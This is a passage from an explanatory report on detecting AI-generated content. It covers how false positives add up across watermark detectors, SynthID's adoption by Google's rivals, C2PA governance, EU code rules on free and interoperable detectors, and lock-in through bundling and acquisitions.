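One detector would wrongly flag about 10 out of 1,000 genuine photographs, but the full set of detectors would wrongly flag about 122 at least once. To bring the combined false alarm rate back to 1%, each detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,300 genuine photographs, and a threshold that strict would make it miss more AI content.

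A good image watermark should have a false positive rate far below 1%. At 1 in 100,000, thirteen detectors together would flag only about one genuine photograph in 7,700. False positives adding up across detectors are a more realistic problem for text, where OpenAI has published its watermark's results at a 1% false positive rate.

### How SynthID spread to Google's rivals

Google introduced SynthID in 2023 to mark the output of its own generators. Two years later, Google's *SynthID Detector* announced a portal for checking content made with Google's tools, which only selected testers could use. Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026).

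That month, OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its service for developers, and in July it added the watermark to audio. Google, which was already working with Nvidia on video, also signed up Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. By July the partners included Apple, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026).

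At first, this did little to help people check a file. Gemini recognized only Google's marks, and OpenAI's checker recognized only OpenAI's, even though both companies used SynthID. On October 7, Google opened its portal to everyone. Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the portal reads marks in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page lists the same companies and doesn't mention ElevenLabs.

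The portal is an improvement because one upload now replaces several. But Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok's checker looks for marks from the tools of its owner, ByteDance, so a clean result from the portal doesn't rule out that either company's tools made the content.

The portal doesn't cover text. Claude's text watermark is a version of Google's method, but Anthropic has its own key and says its test can't show whether another company's AI wrote a passage. For one check to work across companies, they have to share access to their detectors as well as the technique.

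OpenAI now depends on a direct competitor for its most durable image mark. Neither company mentioned a price, a contract length or what would happen to detection if the partnership ended in its May announcement. OpenAI could put a different watermark in new images, but people would still need a SynthID detector for the old ones. OpenAI's images also carry Content Credentials, but these would help only if the metadata had survived.

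Users depend on Google too. They must log in to the portal with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative told Simons that there was no other way in. The EBU notes that people have already built tools that they say remove SynthID. Because several companies now share the watermark, a tool that worked could remove it from images made with any of their products.

For now, the gain looks bigger than the risk, because people need to check one fewer place and OpenAI has kept its own checker. That could change as more companies join. Each new partner makes Google's portal more useful and a rival watermark harder to sell, so later partners would have less power to negotiate terms.

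### Who controls Content Credentials

Neowin's *The Gemini app now tells you if an image is AI-generated* contrasts SynthID, Google's own technology, with C2PA, an open standard. Anyone can build software that reads C2PA's Content Credentials, so a reader isn't tied to the company that made the image, and the power belongs to whoever decides which signatures to trust.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a forger could still sign a fake photograph and label it a camera original. C2PA therefore tests products through a conformance program and keeps a list of approved certificate issuers. A checker that relies on the list will accept OpenAI's signature but warn about one whose issuer isn't listed, even if the signature is mathematically valid. OpenAI had its generators approved under the program in 2026, and says this gives other platforms a trusted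 way to read its metadata and pass it on.

Google, Meta and OpenAI sit on C2PA's steering committee, and Adobe and Microsoft also belong to the coalition. These five companies, all among the thirteen that Indicator and WITNESS examined, sell AI generators and help set the rules for trusting everyone's files. They could adopt security requirements that small competitors can't afford. Reading the metadata costs little, but signing files requires a certificate, secure storage for the private key and staff to keep the product up to standard.

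Some exclusions would happen no matter who was in charge. People who run an image generator on their own computers can usually copy any signing key that comes with it, so a signature made with that key proves little. The European code of practice on marking AI content requires companies to protect their keys but exempts software that runs on users' own computers.

The large firms also decide where the public sees the result. Meta planned to label camera-made pictures on Instagram, using the credentials that Google's Pixel phones attach. The label would help a Pixel owner whose photograph is genuine, but photographers with older phones would get no label, and viewers may come to trust their pictures less as a result.

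### Free detection under the EU code

The European *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses lock-in more directly than any other rule so far. It requires the AI companies that sign it to provide a detector free of charge. A company may charge a fee only if its system has fewer than a million monthly users, the detector is expensive to run, and a single user sends an unreasonably large number of requests. The fee must be fair and in proportion to the cost.

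Even a small company must give free, unlimited access to regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers, civil society groups and educational institutions. A start-up could therefore charge a retailer that screens millions of product photographs, but not a news agency that screens as many images.

This could weaken the hold of detection vendors on European universities. Companies can limit their text detectors to verified experts, but the code counts educational organizations as experts, so a university could test essays for every signatory's watermark for free. These tests would miss unmarked and heavily edited text, so the university might still want a commercial detector, but it could point to the free ones if the vendor proposed a higher price.

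The code also allows a company to retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and can read content marked earlier. If the company shuts the detector down without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business, it must give the detector to regulators, who could still check old files, though the public might not be able to.

Users can also ask for a digitally signed copy of a result. It must include a timestamp, an identifier for the detector, and a hash (a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does). A newspaper could keep this copy as evidence for a disputed story long after it stops using the detector.

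### Four routes to shared detection

By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors interoperable. This duty is stricter in the final code than in earlier drafts, according to Freshfields, a law firm. Separate agreements between each pair of companies would be impractical, because 13 companies would need 78 agreements to recognize one another's marks, and 103 companies would need 5,253. The code instead lets each company choose at least one of four routes to interoperability.

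| Route | How a check works | Who could still control access |
|---|---|---|
| Standard access method | A checking service sends a query to the relevant companies' detectors in a common format | Each company, for its own mark |
| Public signpost | A mark that anyone can read names the detector to use | Each company, for its own mark |
| Shared detector | A consortium runs one detector for all its members' content | The consortium |
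| Another solution | A company achieves comparable results in some other way | Depends on the design |

With a standard access method, a newspaper or a specialist firm could build a single page that queries every company. That would save time, but it wouldn't by itself reduce false alarms. If 103 detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and the page queried them all, about 64% of human-made items would get at least one false alarm. A signpost avoids this because the service runs only the detector named in the signpost. If someone has removed the signpost, though, the service has to try every detector. The two routes work well together, and under the code, services that use the standard access method are to read a signpost where that would avoid unnecessary queries.

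A shared detector would be the easiest to use but would concentrate the most power in one place. The consortium must let any signatory join, treat members neutrally and work with other detectors. The provision doesn't cap the joining fee or set voting rules, so the largest companies could still dominate. It also gives companies that haven't signed the code no right to join. Adobe, Midjourney and ByteDance were not on the European Commission's (2026) published list of AI providers as of November 18.

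Google's portal resembles a shared detector, but Google runs it alone and every company it covers uses Google's watermark. To qualify under the third route, Google would probably have to hand control to a consortium and let in signatories such as Meta that use other watermarks. Google might instead argue that the portal qualifies under the fourth route, which requires "comparable" interoperability and so leaves regulators plenty of room for judgment.

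Combining signposts with a standard access method would give any single company the least power. Each developer would still run the test for its own mark and could fail to flag an embarrassing image, by accident or on purpose, so outsiders would need to keep testing the detectors with images they generated themselves.

Progress was mixed by late November. The code's section for AI providers had 103 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, up from the 82 that Indicator counted earlier. OpenAI had opened its image and audio checks to outside developers, but its verification page still covered only its own tools. Reinisch (2026) described Meta's public checker as a "research demo" in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*.

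According to the code, the industry had not yet developed interoperability standards for watermarks as of June. The European Commission planned to launch two task forces in September to share good practice and improve the methods, but on November 18 its page still described the launch as upcoming. With little time left before the February deadline, companies may find it easier to join an existing system such as Google's than to agree on a new standard.

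Massin, who heads Google's public policy work with the EU institutions, warns that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse the people they are meant to help. That is a fair concern, but Google would also benefit commercially if the industry solved the problem by adopting SynthID as its standard.

### Detection inside a larger contract

Selling a detector together with other software can keep rivals out even if the detector is mediocre. While Turnitin's AI detector was free to its customers, a competitor had to persuade universities to pay for something they already had. Once Turnitin charged for it separately, universities could drop just the detector, as San Francisco State did, and a rival could try to offer a lower price. At California State University, the detector made up about 15% of the Turnitin bill in 2025.

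Leaving Turnitin's plagiarism service is harder. The service compares new essays with a large archive of past student work, which a new competitor would lack. A university that wants to keep the service might accept a poor AI detector from the same company to avoid running two systems.

Publishing platforms bundle detectors too. A Substack writer who distrusts Pangram can't replace the site's built-in scan with another detector. Moving the newsletter elsewhere would remove the scan button, but readers could still paste the text into Pangram.

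Cloud companies are taking a similar approach with businesses. In May 2026, Google launched a detection service on its cloud platform for AI agents, initially for a group of trusted partners. The service is meant to recognize content from Google's models and other popular models, and Google suggests using it to prevent insurance fraud. IT Brief New Zealand describes media authentication as part of a wider push by cloud providers to sell risk-management products.

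An insurer that already keeps its claims photographs on Google's cloud could add this detector with little work. A specialist's detector might be more accurate, but the insurer would have to approve a second supplier and send it customers' photographs. After a year, staff would also have built their fraud rules around Google's scores, which another company's scores may not match. The insurer could make switching easier by keeping a sample of photographs whose origin it knows and testing competing detectors on them before each renewal.

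### When a developer buys its tester

An AI developer can also remove a customer's alternative by buying an independent testing firm. If a firm tests models for ten developers and one of them buys it, the other nine must either reveal weaknesses in their unreleased models to a competitor or pay to move their tests elsewhere. Businesses that use the firm's tools to compare models would have reason to ask whether the new owner's models get easier tests.

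The buyer might promise to keep the tools open source and to keep supporting its rivals' models. An open-source license offers some protection, because anyone can copy the existing code and continue developing it. But tests go out of date as models and attacks change, and the people who know how to update them would now work for the buyer. The promise to support rivals is harder to enforce, because the buyer could keep supporting their models but make new tests available for its own months earlier.

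A company that buys a testing firm can still improve its own safety, because the testers get better access to its systems and can find faults before release. Their work then becomes an internal check, which creates conflicts of interest, and customers who want an outside opinion must find another firm.

### Why integrated checks may still be worth it

People are more likely to use a check that is already in front of them, since few would visit a separate website every time they doubted a picture. According to Google, people had used the check in its Gemini app 50 million times by May 2026, when the company was about to add it to Search and Chrome. That is about one check for every 2,000 images and videos that Google had marked. The figure doesn't show how many people ran the checks or whether the answers were right. Labels that appear automatically, such as those planned for Instagram, could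 reach many more people.

Integration also saves money. A small developer that adopts an existing watermark doesn't have to invent its own, build a detector or defend both against attackers. The EU code allows signatories to use another company's technology and rely on its test results, but they remain responsible for complying with the law. If regulators banned such arrangements to protect competition, small developers would face the highest costs.

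These benefits don't require a closed system. A browser could offer the same convenience with a single button that sends a doubtful image to whichever company's detector the signpost names. In October, Gemini was Google's most convenient check, but it recognized only Google's own marks. People who also wanted to check for OpenAI's marks had to find the portal and log in. Google already has software that reads its partners' marks, so it could add those checks to Gemini and Chrome before the February deadline.
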